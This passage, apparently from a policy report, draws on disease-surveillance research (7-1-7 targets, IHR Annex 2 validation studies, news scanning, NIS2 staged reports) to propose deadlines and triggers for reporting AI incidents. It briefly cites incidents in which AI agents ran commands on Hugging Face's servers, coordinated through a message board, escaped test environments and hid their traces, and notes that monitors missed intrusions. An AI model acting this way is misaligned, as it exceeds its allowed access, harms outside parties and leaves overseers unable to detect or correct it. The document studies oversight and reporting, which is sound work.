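The results for measles depend heavily on R. Published estimates range from 8 to 30, and the model uses 8. With an R of 15, the product would be 6.3 instead of 3.4. But these estimates apply to a population without immunity. R is much lower in a well-vaccinated country like the Netherlands, so the model overestimates how quickly a typical measles case would spread out of control there.

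### Too late for one purpose and early enough for another

Reports take longer to reach national officials. *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases* (Jajosky and Groseclose, 2004) measured how long after symptoms began reports of seven diseases reached the CDC's national system in 1999–2001. The median delay ranged from 12 days for meningococcal disease to 40 days for pertussis. The study compared these delays with each disease's incubation period, a rough guide to how soon the next round of cases would appear. For hepatitis A, 62% of reports arrived within one incubation period, compared with 23% for meningococcal disease and 4% for salmonellosis.

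The CDC's reporting rules caused some of the delay, since states sent their data only once a week. Some states also waited for laboratory confirmation, although the CDC recommends reporting suspected cases. Delays varied widely between states. For meningococcal disease, the median time from laboratory result to national report was 2 days in one state and 117 in another. Jajosky and Groseclose left out 26% of cases because the dates were missing or unusable, so the true medians could be higher or lower.

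The paper concluded that, except for hepatitis A, the reports came too late to help states respond to multistate outbreaks. But they were early enough for following trends, allocating money and checking whether control programmes worked. Whether a 20-day delay is acceptable therefore depends on how the CDC wants to use the report.

### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021, public health researchers proposed the 7-1-7 target as a common standard. Under it, a country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible health authority within 1 day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within 7 days of notification. These actions include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the public.

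Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues applied the 7-1-7 target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda (*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, 2023). More recent evaluations cover Thailand (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, 2026), Liberia (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, 2026) and Cambodia (Mom, Seng and colleagues, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, 2026).

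| Study | Events | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Response completed in 7 days | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bochner and colleagues, five countries | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Watakulsin and colleagues, Thailand | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| Jetoh and colleagues, Liberia | 134 | 72% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Mom and colleagues, Cambodia | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |

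The Thai percentages leave out events with missing dates, and only 827 events had all the dates needed for the last column. If officials kept worse records of the outbreaks they handled badly, the true figures are lower. In the five-country study, officials chose which events to include. The 7-1-7 Alliance, which promotes the target, supported the three national studies.

In all four studies, the median time from detection to notification was less than a day. A stricter notification deadline would save very little time in a typical outbreak, because most of the delay comes before and after that step. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) found that countries across Africa notified 73.5% of 83 outbreaks within a day, but detected only 39.8% in under three days. In Thailand, however, officials missed the target for notification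 more often than for any other step.

The causes of delay differ by step. Detection is slow mainly because patients put off seeing a doctor or health workers don't suspect the disease. Low suspicion accounted for 12 of the 41 obstacles to detection that Bochner and colleagues recorded. Notification fails when the person who finds the outbreak doesn't pass it on, when agencies coordinate badly or when the internet connection is poor. Responses usually wait for money, transport and laboratory results. In Liberia, money and transport problems made up about two-thirds of the obstacles to response, and officials mentioned broken motorbikes and fuel shortages.

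Outbreaks do the most damage when they spread unrecognised for a long time. According to *The geography of waiting*, the 2022 Ebola outbreak in Uganda spread for about six weeks before anyone confirmed a case, and the West African epidemic that began in December 2013 spread for nearly three months before WHO heard about it. No notification deadline could have shortened those periods. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*, which covers 81 outbreaks in Uganda, found that frequent experience with similar diseases was one of the best predictors of a quick reaction. AI developers and their regulators have little experience of this kind.

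A country can also look faster than it was because of when the clock starts. In May 2026, a virus closely related to Ebola crossed into Uganda from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026), in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*, report that Uganda met all three targets, with detection in 6 days, notification in less than 1 and response in 2. They started the clock when the first confirmed case crossed the border. That is a fair way to judge Uganda's officials, but it leaves out the time the virus had already been spreading in Congo.

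A more basic weakness of 7-1-7 is that it sets the same limits for every disease. An outbreak can meet the target even if eight days pass between emergence and notification. That is about the Dutch reporting delay for measles, which is far too long according to the Dutch model. The comparison is rough, since the target applies to outbreaks and the model to individual patients. But some Thai health officials made the same objection, telling Watakulsin and colleagues that certain events must be detected in much less than seven days and notified within hours. Thai law already allows only 3 hours to report any of 13 dangerous diseases, such as Ebola and plague, but 7 days for 57 others. There is also no good evidence yet that meeting the target saves lives, and Bochner and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

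### Setting a deadline by the harm it can prevent

A report prevents harm only if somebody can act on it in time. The longest useful deadline is therefore

deadline = time until the harm is done − time to recognise the event − time the recipient needs to act

Suppose a flaw in a widely used software tool will do most of its damage within 10 days of the first incident. If the developer takes 4 days to recognise the problem and the authority needs 2 days to warn the tool's other users, the reporting deadline can be no longer than 4 days. If the developer takes 9 days, no deadline will help, because even an immediate report would lead to a warning on day 11. The developer would need better monitoring to recognise the problem sooner, just as doctors would need to diagnose pertussis earlier.

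The formula also justifies long deadlines for slow harms. *How mathematical modelling can inform outbreak response vaccination* describes a model of yellow fever in Angola in which delaying vaccination by 60 days would have more than doubled the deaths. The extra deaths build up over weeks, so it probably mattered little whether the first report took one day or three.

### Three uses of a report about AI

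An authority can use a report about an AI incident to help stop it, to warn others exposed to the same fault, or to learn how to prevent similar incidents. Each use has its own deadline. The incidents of 2026 are too few and too varied to fit a model like the Dutch one, so the deadlines below are rough judgments.

| Use | Who has to act | Deadline | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping an event under way | The developer, the victim, their cloud providers | About an hour for a call to the victim, and 24 hours at most for the authority | How fast harm builds up, and whether officials can do anything the developer can't |
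| Warning others | Other developers, software makers, users | 1 to 3 days | How many others have the same fault, how often it causes harm, and how fast they can fix it |
| Learning | Regulators, researchers, all developers | 1 to 2 months, or before the developer restarts the activity | How long the lesson stays relevant |

**Stopping an event.** The developer can usually switch off its own model without telling anyone. A report helps if the damage continues elsewhere, for instance because the model has stolen passwords or left software running on a victim's machines. The developer should therefore contact the victim first, since the victim can disconnect the machines. Reporting to an authority helps mainly if the developer can't identify or reach the victim.

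The July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about 108 hours, gives some idea of how quickly a report must arrive. If OpenAI had noticed the first action and called within 24 hours, Hugging Face would have been warned before the agents ran commands on its servers. A call after 72 hours would have come while the agents were already running commands there, and a report after 15 days would have come 11 days after the attack ended. But OpenAI noticed too late for any of these deadlines to help.

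Harm that multiplies would require even faster reports. If an AI agent copied itself or recruited other agents, and the damage doubled every six hours, the damage would grow 16-fold in 24 hours and about 4,000-fold in 72. A legal deadline would do little to limit harm growing that fast, and developers would need controls that shut the system down automatically. It is unknown whether real AI incidents can grow like this for long, and this may be the most important missing information for setting a deadline.

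**Warning others** is the use of a report that most resembles contact tracing. The Dutch results show that a report that comes too late to stop the first patient from infecting others may still stop those people from spreading the infection further, and the same is probably true of AI. OpenAI's disclosure came too late for Hugging Face, but within days it led Anthropic to find three intrusions of its own.

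The value of a faster warning depends on how many other developers have the fault and how often it leads to an incident. Suppose ten other developers use the same faulty test environment, and each has a 1% chance per day of an incident. Together they would average one incident every ten days. If the warning takes 15 days to reach them, they would have an average of 1.5 incidents before it arrives, compared with 0.3 if it takes 3 days. With a hundred developers, the averages would be 15 and 3. These numbers are invented, but an authority could estimate the real ones by asking developers which tools and testing partners they share.

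A deadline of one to three days is realistic here because a warning only has to describe the fault, not prove what caused the damage. The authority also has to pass the warning on quickly. If that takes two weeks, it hardly matters whether the developer took one day or three, and the outbreak studies suggest that responding is often slower than notifying. The underreporting formula has a rough equivalent here, since a shorter deadline doesn't help companies exposed to a fault that its discoverer never reports.

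A report meant for learning has to be complete and accurate, which takes time. METR's correction to OpenAI's account of the agents' motives came about six weeks after the first announcement. The American disease data were useful for following trends even when they arrived weeks late, so the EU template's 60 days for a final report after an incident is resolved seems reasonable. But the developer has to preserve its logs immediately, because without them there may be nothing to learn from.

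Sometimes an event is a better deadline than a date. In July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests too early. A rule requiring a short account of the compromised internal service before the tests resumed might have prevented this, but a rule allowing 60 days to report the lessons would not have. The release of a new model can also be a better deadline than a date, because if developers replace their models every few months, a thorough report that takes a year will describe a system that hardly anyone still uses.

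## Tests of the criteria that trigger disease notification

A deadline is no use if people can't tell which events to report. Researchers have tested Annex 2, the test that governments use to decide whether to notify WHO of a health event, much as they would a medical screening test. They ask people which of a set of events they would report and compare the answers with experts' judgments. Such studies measure how well a trigger's wording separates important events from unimportant ones, but not whether a government that recognises a reportable event will report it.

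### How Annex 2 works

Governments must notify WHO of every case of smallpox, polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. They must work through four questions for cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, and any other event that might concern other countries, including events with an unknown cause.

| Question | Any one of these is enough for a "yes" |
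|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Many cases or deaths for the place and time; potential for a high impact; a need for outside help |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown cause, unusual symptoms or unusual severity; a disease that the country had eliminated or never reported |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A link to similar events abroad; anything that could carry the disease across a border |
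| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events in the past; suspect goods that cross borders; an international gathering or tourist area; questions from foreign officials or media |

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Otherwise it waits and reassesses the event if it learns more.

Suppose a hospital has five pneumonia patients and no laboratory can identify the cause, which makes the event unusual. If one of the patients is a nurse, the event may also be serious, because Annex 2 gives cases among health staff as an example of high impact. With a yes to both questions, the government would have to notify WHO even though nobody has died. Two yeses are easy to reach, and an inquiry from a foreign journalist can be enough for one of them.

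### Why WHO gave up the closed list

WHO's *Global Crises* (2002) gives two reasons for abandoning the old treaty's list of three diseases. New diseases keep emerging, so any list "could become obsolete the day after it was printed". And a case of a listed disease doesn't always threaten other countries, since the danger also depends on the size of the outbreak, how fast it spreads and how close it is to a border or airport. In screening terms, the list had poor sensitivity and specificity. When SARS spread around the world in 2003, the treaty did not require any government to report it.

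WHO first tried to replace the diseases with syndromes, groups of symptoms that doctors can report before they know the cause. It tested five syndromes in 22 countries between 1997 and 1999, then dropped the idea. According to WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2001), countries found syndromes hard to report, and syndromes could not be tied to preset rules for controlling their spread.

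WHO then developed the criteria with the Swedish Institute for Infectious Disease Control. It tried them in its own outbreak work before testing them with member states, as WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003) describes. In one exercise, the *Scenario worksheet* (2003), participants wrote their own answers to questions about a cholera scenario before discussing them as a group. This let the organisers see how consistently people applied the draft. The experts who finalised Annex 2 recommended in WHO's *Instrumento de decisión para la evaluación y notificación de eventos* (2005) that countries validate the annex every two or three years and that WHO use the results to revise it.

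The 2024 amendments, set out in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), barely changed the test, keeping the four questions and the two-of-four rule. They took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The new text emphasises that governments should apply the questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which is how Covid-19 first appeared. The polio entry also seems broader. It used to cover only wild-type virus, but *International Health Regulations 2005*, the British government's protocol for communicating with WHO, now refers simply to "polioviruses".

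### Ten invented events

Each country has a focal point, an office responsible for contacting WHO about such events. For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues invited the focal points of 193 countries to judge whether ten fictitious events were notifiable, and 142 took part. A panel of seven experts judged the same events, and their verdict counted as correct if at least five of them agreed. They judged five events notifiable and four not, but did not reach that level of agreement on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.

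The typical focal point correctly identified four of the five notifiable events (a sensitivity of 80%) and correctly judged two of the other four not notifiable (a specificity of 50%). These figures are very rough because there were so few events. Four out of five is statistically compatible with a true sensitivity from about 28% to 99%.

The figures for agreement are more reliable because each event had up to 142 answers. Median agreement on whether to notify was 78%. It was 80% for the six events that most focal points wanted to report and 55% for the other four. At least 9% of focal points did not answer "yes" for a case of polio, which is always notifiable.

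Focal points agreed when the danger was obvious, as with drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic. They disagreed about whether a moderate rise in dengue was serious, because Annex 2 doesn't specify how large a rise has to be. Most thought an event involving bacteria that resisted every antibiotic was serious, so the decision depended on whether it was unusual. Either answer was defensible, because antibiotic resistance had been growing for years but total resistance was still rare. The experts had similar trouble. On 9 of 36 occasions, fewer than five of them gave the same answer to one of the four questions.

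About 64% of focal points broke the two-of-four rule at least once, and overall they reported less than it required. Following the rule strictly would have lowered their typical specificity to 25%, with no significant gain in sensitivity, so their own judgment filtered out some of the false alarms the rule would have produced.

### 175 real events

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, ran a much larger test on real events. They took a published list of 335 emerging infectious diseases from 1940 to 2004 and worked backwards from the most recent until they had 175 usable events. The events included new pathogens, drug-resistant strains and known diseases that had become more common.

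One investigator answered the four questions for each event, using only information available when it happened. Three experts then judged four statements with hindsight: that the event had been serious, that it had been unusual, that it had spread internationally and that it had led to travel or trade restrictions. Each expert scored each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and a positive total counted as a yes. An event counted as important if at least two statements got a yes. The experts worked separately and didn't know which events the investigator had chosen to report.

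| | Important | Unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Not reported | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The sensitivity was 96% (44 of 46 important events) and the specificity was 38% (49 of 129 other events). The positive predictive value was 35.5% (44 of 124), though the paper gives it as 35.8%. If the investigator had reported all 175 events, 26% of the reports would have been about important ones. Using Annex 2 therefore meant 51 fewer reports to WHO, but it missed two important events and made each report only somewhat more likely to be about an important one.

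The investigator and the experts agreed much more on some questions than on others:

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Serious | 49.7% |
| Unusual or unexpected | 58.3% |
| International spread | 81.1% |
| Travel or trade restrictions | 96.0% |

The investigator's judgements of seriousness matched the experts' about as often as a coin toss would have. Vague wording is probably part of the reason, but the investigator also had to predict what the experts already knew. The 96% agreement on restrictions may be misleadingly high, because if very few events led to restrictions, two people who almost always answered "no" would almost always agree.

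The study had only one investigator, so it can't show how much the results would vary from person to person. The investigator could recognise famous outbreaks, and applied the criteria rigidly, without the judgment that focal points use. The investigator also faced no political or economic pressure. The study covered only emerging infections, so its results may not apply to chemical leaks or radiation accidents.

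If officials stop an outbreak early because someone reported it, experts may later judge it unimportant, making a useful report look like a false alarm. This would make the trigger's specificity look worse than it is. The sensitivity of 96%, on the other hand, may be too high. The experts used the same four criteria as Annex 2 to decide what was important, so a danger that the criteria overlook could never count as a miss.

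### When few events matter

About a quarter of the events in the study were important, probably a much higher share than among all the events health officials come across. Suppose only 20 out of 1,000 events were important. With the same sensitivity and specificity as in the study, Annex 2 would catch 19 of them and produce about 608 false alarms. Only 3% of the reports would be about important events, compared with 2% if officials reported everything.

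Edelstein and colleagues argue that the low specificity is acceptable because missing an important event would do much more harm than a false alarm. By the cost rule, reports with a predictive value of 3% are worth making if a miss is at least 32 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for a possible pandemic. But their argument depends on there being few reports, and they warn that false alarms could become a problem if governments used Annex 2 more often. In that case, Edelstein and colleagues would define "serious" and "unusual" more specifically and train focal points to screen out trivial events first.

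The volume was low at the time. According to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*, WHO's secure website listed only 24 events reported by the United States by December 2011, or about five a year. Officials probably screen out most trivial events before applying Annex 2, so the real predictive value should be higher than 3%. But Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit that found focal points were not yet a major source of early information. They suspect the causes were weak surveillance, poor communication and politics, since focal points could recognise most notifiable events when given the facts.

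### Lists and open criteria for AI

A short list works well for events that people can identify without much judgment. A government with a confirmed case of smallpox cannot dispute that it is serious. An AI list would need entries that are just as easy to check, such as a model running commands on an outsider's computer without permission. Engineers could usually establish this from logs, without deciding what the model intended.

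But AI changes quickly, and a list would soon have gaps. Lawmakers writing one in 2025 might well not have foreseen anything like the message board that OpenAI's agents used. Open criteria can cover behaviour that nobody foresaw. The 2024 wording on respiratory clusters is a useful compromise between the two, because it describes a pattern that doctors can recognise before anyone has named the disease.

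Open criteria leave the decision to the reporter's judgment, which is their weakness. In the survey by Haustein and colleagues, this judgment reduced false alarms, but the focal points answered anonymously and had nothing at stake. An AI developer has reasons to use that discretion to avoid reporting its own model.

It also matters how many criteria an event must meet. Suppose that a trigger has four criteria, and that an important event has a 70% chance of meeting each one and an unimportant event has a 30% chance. If the criteria are independent, the results are:

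| Criteria required | Important events reported | Unimportant events reported |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 76% |
| Any two | 92% | 35% |
| Any three | 65% | 8% |
| All four | 24% | 1% |

Annex 2 requires notification when an event meets any two of its criteria, while California's test for deceptive models requires every element. Lawmakers who want more incidents reported could keep California's criteria but require fewer of them.

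Worked examples could help people interpret words like "serious" and "deceptive", and most surveyed users of Annex 2 wanted more of them. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, surveyed 133 focal points. Although 95% found Annex 2 always or usually useful, 68% wanted more case scenarios for training and 50% wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. WHO had already added some scenarios to its guidance, according to the Pan American Health Organization's page *WHO guidance annex 2 international health regulations*. These studies did not test whether scenarios make people's answers more consistent.

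Focal points disagreed even though Annex 2 gives examples under its questions. One reason may be that every example illustrates a "yes", and people also need to see cases that fall just short. For "deceptive", guidance could contrast a model that deletes its logs after leaving a test environment with one that leaves through the same flaw and records what it did. For "serious", it could contrast a model that copies customers' passwords with one that opens a public web page it was told not to visit. Regulators may disagree about where to draw these lines, but settling this in advance is better than leaving it to a developer's lawyers during an incident.

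### A validation study for AI triggers

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for an AI reporting trigger. Researchers could run one by adapting the two studies in Annex 2.

They would first need enough events. For a 95% confidence interval, the approximate number is

events needed = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity or specificity and d is the margin of error. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 10 percentage points, they would need 35 important events. Specificity has to be measured more precisely, because a fall from 95% to 85% would triple the number of false alarms. Measuring a specificity of about 95% to within 3 points would take around 200 unimportant events.

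Developers' monitors flag huge numbers of unimportant events, but important events are scarce. To collect enough important ones, researchers could start with the public incidents of 2026, ask developers for confidential cases and invent the rest. They should report results for real and invented events separately, because the invented ones may be too clear-cut.

Each event would have several files, each showing what the developer knew on a particular date. The Hugging Face breach, for example, could have files for 27 June, 5 July and 20 July. Different people would judge each file, so that no judge knew what happened next. This would show whether a trigger would have required a report and, if so, when it would first have done so.

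The participants should include developers' lawyers and engineers as well as government officials. Researchers would randomly assign each participant one of four triggers: the state laws' definition, the EU's, the federal definition of a control incident, or a two-of-four rule like Annex 2. If 120 people each judged 40 events, every event would get about 20 judgments, or 5 under each trigger. Giving worked examples to a random half of the participants would test whether the examples help.

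The researchers could also ask some participants to act as lawyers protecting the developer and others to act as neutral officials. If the lawyers reported far fewer events under one trigger than the officials, that trigger would be easy to evade. The Annex 2 studies made no such comparison. Role-playing can't reproduce the pressure of a real incident, so the gap in a real incident would probably be larger.

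A separate panel would read everything that later came to light and then decide which events were important. It could consider whether an authority would have wanted to know about each event within three days, given what might have happened and what the authority could have done. This would avoid counting a successful early warning as a false alarm. The panel shouldn't use any of the triggers' own criteria. With seven panellists, a verdict could require five votes, as in the study by Haustein and colleagues. Events without a clear verdict would be analysed separately.

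Important events would make up about 15% of this sample, far more than in a developer's real logs, so the researchers would have to recalculate the predictive value for more realistic shares, such as 2% or 0.1%. At 0.1%, even a trigger with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would produce about 55 false alarms for every important event it caught.

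## How warning systems act on unconfirmed signals

A report is most useful early in an incident, before the reporter knows much about it. Health agencies and cybersecurity authorities deal with this mainly by letting people report before they are sure and correct themselves later. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the records of systems in operation. These records show how often alerts turn out to be true, but not what would have happened without the alerts, and they often have gaps. For example, Talwar and Kirk (2026), in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, counted 951 events in the focal point's database but couldn't tell when the events had begun or which ones Australia had passed on to WHO.

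### Suspected, probable and confirmed cases

Health agencies grade cases by the strength of the evidence. Typically, a suspected case has the right symptoms, a probable case also has a link to a known patient or some supporting test result, and a confirmed case has a positive result from a specific laboratory test. Lawmakers can then set a reporting deadline that runs from when a case is first suspected.

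*Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations* (Armstrong, McNabb and colleagues, 2010) reports a 2009 survey of the chief epidemiologists of the US states and Washington, DC, which 47 of 51 answered. More than 90% of these jurisdictions required reports of suspected and probable cases of the four always-notifiable diseases within 24 hours. The paper also reports how many accepted suspicion alone, both for reports to the state and for the state's own notice to the CDC.

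| Disease | Suspicion is enough for a report to the state | Suspicion is enough for the state to notify the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| New influenza type | 37 of 44 (84%) | 29 of 45 (64%) |
| SARS | 41 of 45 (91%) | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| Smallpox | 41 of 45 (91%) | 33 of 45 (73%) |
| Polio | 37 of 45 (82%) | 27 of 45 (60%) |

States wanted more evidence before passing on a report than they asked of the doctors who sent it. The same could easily happen inside an AI company, where an engineer reports to a security team, which reports to lawyers, who decide whether to tell the authority. If each of them wants a little more proof than the one before, a low legal threshold won't produce early reports.

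Grading also seems to work better for named dangers. Among the states, 96% said they would notify the CDC of suspected and probable cases of the four diseases within 24 hours, but only 60% said they would always do so for an unusual case or outbreak. The states were describing their own rules and intentions, so practice may have been worse.

### An outbreak that tested negative

Waiting for confirmation can do harm, as it did in the Ebola-like outbreak that began in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and reached Uganda in May 2026. Most of the dates below come from WHO (2026), the agency's first public notice of the outbreak.

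| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | The first known patient, a health worker, falls ill |
| 30 April | A laboratory tests the first samples for Ebola, with negative results |
| 5 May | WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness that has killed four health workers in four days |
| 13 May | A rapid response team investigates |
| 15 May | A laboratory in Kinshasa confirms Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the usual Ebola virus, and the government declares an outbreak |

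The date of the first test comes from the head of Congo's national laboratory, whom Michigan Public (2026) quoted. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that the machine used for the early tests detects only the usual Ebola virus, so a patient who tested negative could still have had Ebola disease caused by another species of virus.

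By 15 May there were 246 suspected Ebola cases and 80 deaths. The outbreak was five times larger when officials announced it than the West African epidemic had been at the same stage, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026). WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) reported 1,094 confirmed cases and 277 deaths in Congo by 22 June.

Nobody can say how many of these deaths the wait caused. Fighting in Ituri kept response teams away, and WHO also blamed health workers' failure to suspect Ebola. But ten days passed between the alert and the confirmation, and officials didn't need to know the species to isolate patients, trace their contacts or warn Uganda. Annex 2 didn't require confirmation either. An event that is serious and unusual is enough for a notification, and an unknown illness that kills four health workers is arguably both. Yet WHO wrote in its notice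 of 16 May that it was still following up with both governments about the official notification.

The negative tests may not have been an isolated problem. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) describes four other groups of suspicious illnesses in Congo, Burundi and South Sudan in March and April. Officials never publicly identified a cause for any of them. The illnesses may have been unrelated to the outbreak, but they suggest that investigators often stop once the common tests come back negative.

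AI developers could make the same mistake, because a monitor built to catch known kinds of misbehaviour may miss a new one. For example, Anthropic's first search of its test records missed one of its four intrusions. A developer should keep a suspected incident open until it has found another explanation, even if the first check finds nothing.

### Consulting WHO in confidence

Under Article 8 of the *International Health Regulations 2005*, a government can consult WHO before anyone knows whether an event is notifiable. The article covers events that don't require notification, especially those for which the government lacks the information to work through Annex 2. The government can ask WHO to help assess the evidence. The original treaty allowed governments to keep WHO advised of such events, and under the 2024 amendments they "should". The amended text applies to 182 of the treaty's 196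 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page.

WHO normally doesn't tell other governments what it learns in a consultation. It may share the information if the event becomes an international emergency, if WHO confirms that the disease has spread abroad, or if control measures are likely to fail. It must first consult the government concerned. This gives governments some protection when they speak early, but they can't use a consultation to hide a serious outbreak.

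In *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, Li and Li (2019) reviewed the emails of WHO's Western Pacific office from September 2006 to January 2017. They found 89 notifications but only 14 consultations, which came from 5 of the region's 27 countries. None of the 14 events became an international emergency.

The consultations may still have been useful. *IHR Operational Processes*, a set of WHO slides by Hamblion, counts nearly 5,000 reported events and 7 international emergencies between 2007 and 2022, or about one emergency per 700 events. At that rate, 14 consultations would be expected to include about 0.02 emergencies. The low number of consultations is more informative. There was little more than one a year, so they were no burden on WHO, but most governments in the region never used the channel.

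### Asking about rumours

Under Articles 9 and 10 of the International Health Regulations, WHO can take a report from a journalist, a doctor or another country and ask the government concerned to verify it, without waiting for that government to report the event itself. The government must reply within 24 hours and provide whatever public health information it has. If it refuses WHO's offer to help assess the event, and the danger is great enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows.

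Governments don't always meet the 24-hour deadline for replying to WHO. Li and Li found evidence of a reply within 24 hours for 8 of 13 requests, though they probably missed many requests that went through WHO's country offices. Hamblion reports that 66% of replies in 2022 came within 24 to 48 hours. WHO was already getting quick answers before the current treaty. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) found that WHO verified most reports from 1997 to 1999 within a few days, and important ones usually within 48 hours. Asking governments may therefore matter more than the legal deadline.

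The reporting provisions of the three US state laws appear to contain nothing like Article 10. A similar provision could have helped in July, when Hugging Face announced its breach four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. An official could have asked every frontier developer on the day of the announcement whether the agents were theirs, and required an answer within 24 hours. OpenAI might have replied that the agents were not its own as far as it knew, but someone would have had to search the logs first.

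### Scanning the news

WHO also looks for outbreaks that nobody has reported to it. Its staff use a system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which collects news articles, social media posts and official websites. Health officials call this event-based surveillance. The numbers shrink quickly between the first scan and the final assessment:

| Stage | WHO, average month | WHO, 15–21 June 2026 |
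|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | 60,000 | 666,000 |
| Relevant signals | 1,000 | 36 |
| Signals passed on for attention | 40 | 23 |
| New events | 35 | 4 |
| Rapid risk assessments | 5 | 1 |

The monthly figures come from Hamblion and the weekly ones from the *Weekly Epidemiological Record*. The two sources use somewhat different definitions, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Slides from WHO (2025) also describe an earlier stage, in which software retrieves 9 million items a month. National agencies also screen the news. South Korea's agency found 425 events of possible concern among 99,945 items over five months in 2023, according to *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*.

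According to *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023), analysts compare an uncertain signal with other reports and past trends, then discard it, watch it for up to two weeks or ask for verification. They reassess the risk of a verified event whenever they learn something new. In the paper's invented example, an analyst finds a news article about unexplained deaths, suspects cholera and asks WHO's country office to check. The office confirms the report the next day, and WHO completes an in-depth risk assessment two or three days after that.

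Searching more sources brings rapidly diminishing returns. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) compared a narrow and a wide search at Germany's public health institute over two weeks in 2023. The narrow search covered 56 sources and caught 15 of the 20 threats that the institute reported. The wide search covered more than 1,000 sources and caught 16, typically half a day sooner, but staff had to screen 35,546 articles instead of 1,138. The institute found the other four threats through restricted official channels, which a wider news search could not have replaced.

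Counting articles without reading them works badly. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) compared jumps in the number of influenza reports on EIOS and HealthMap, a similar system, with laboratory data from 24 countries. The jumps matched 175 of 238 seasonal outbreaks (74%), but matched only 22 (9%) within two weeks of their start. This was a hard test, because newspapers have little reason to cover the start of an ordinary flu season, and it left out the human analysts who normally read the articles.

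Alerts from doctors and clinics can also have a low predictive value. *Electronic surveillance of outbreaks in Lebanon* (Ghosn, Nasredine and colleagues, 2008) tested software that searched doctors' and hospitals' reports of four diseases for unusual increases. *Evaluation of the electronic Early Warning and Response Network (EWARN) system* (Lubogo, Karanja and colleagues, 2022) studied alerts that health workers in Somalia sent by mobile phone.

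| System | Alerts investigated | True alerts | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, first 28 weeks of 2005 | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Lebanon, first 26 weeks of 2007 | 22 | 11 | 50% |
| Somalia, 2017–2020 | 792 | 112 | 14% |

Between the two periods, Lebanon moved from weekly to daily searches. It found four more real clusters of cases but also raised seven more false alarms. The alerts still came about five weeks after the first cases, because doctors had to report these diseases only once a month. More frequent searches don't remove a delay in reporting, and the same applies to an AI developer that reviews its logs monthly.

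Somalia's network produced about six false alarms for every true one. Investigating alarms was still worthwhile if missing an outbreak was more than six times as bad as following up a false alarm, which seems likely for cholera. The bigger problem was capacity, since staff verified only 9% of alerts.

### Staged reports under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing, builds uncertainty into the timetable. It covers incidents that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage. Article 23 sets out these steps:

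| Deadline | What the organisation must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning that states, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | An update with a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical signs that could help others spot the same attack |
| One month after the 72-hour report | A final report on the incident, its likely cause, the remedies and any effects in other countries |

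If the incident is still ongoing after a month, the organisation sends a progress report, then a final report within a month of dealing with the incident. Officials can also ask for updates in between. They should respond within 24 hours of the early warning where possible and give advice if the organisation wants it, which gives companies a practical reason to report early. The EU's template for AI incidents also has stages, but its shortest deadline for a first report is two days.

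As under the AI laws, a company can still gain time by investigating slowly, because the NIS2 clock starts only at awareness.

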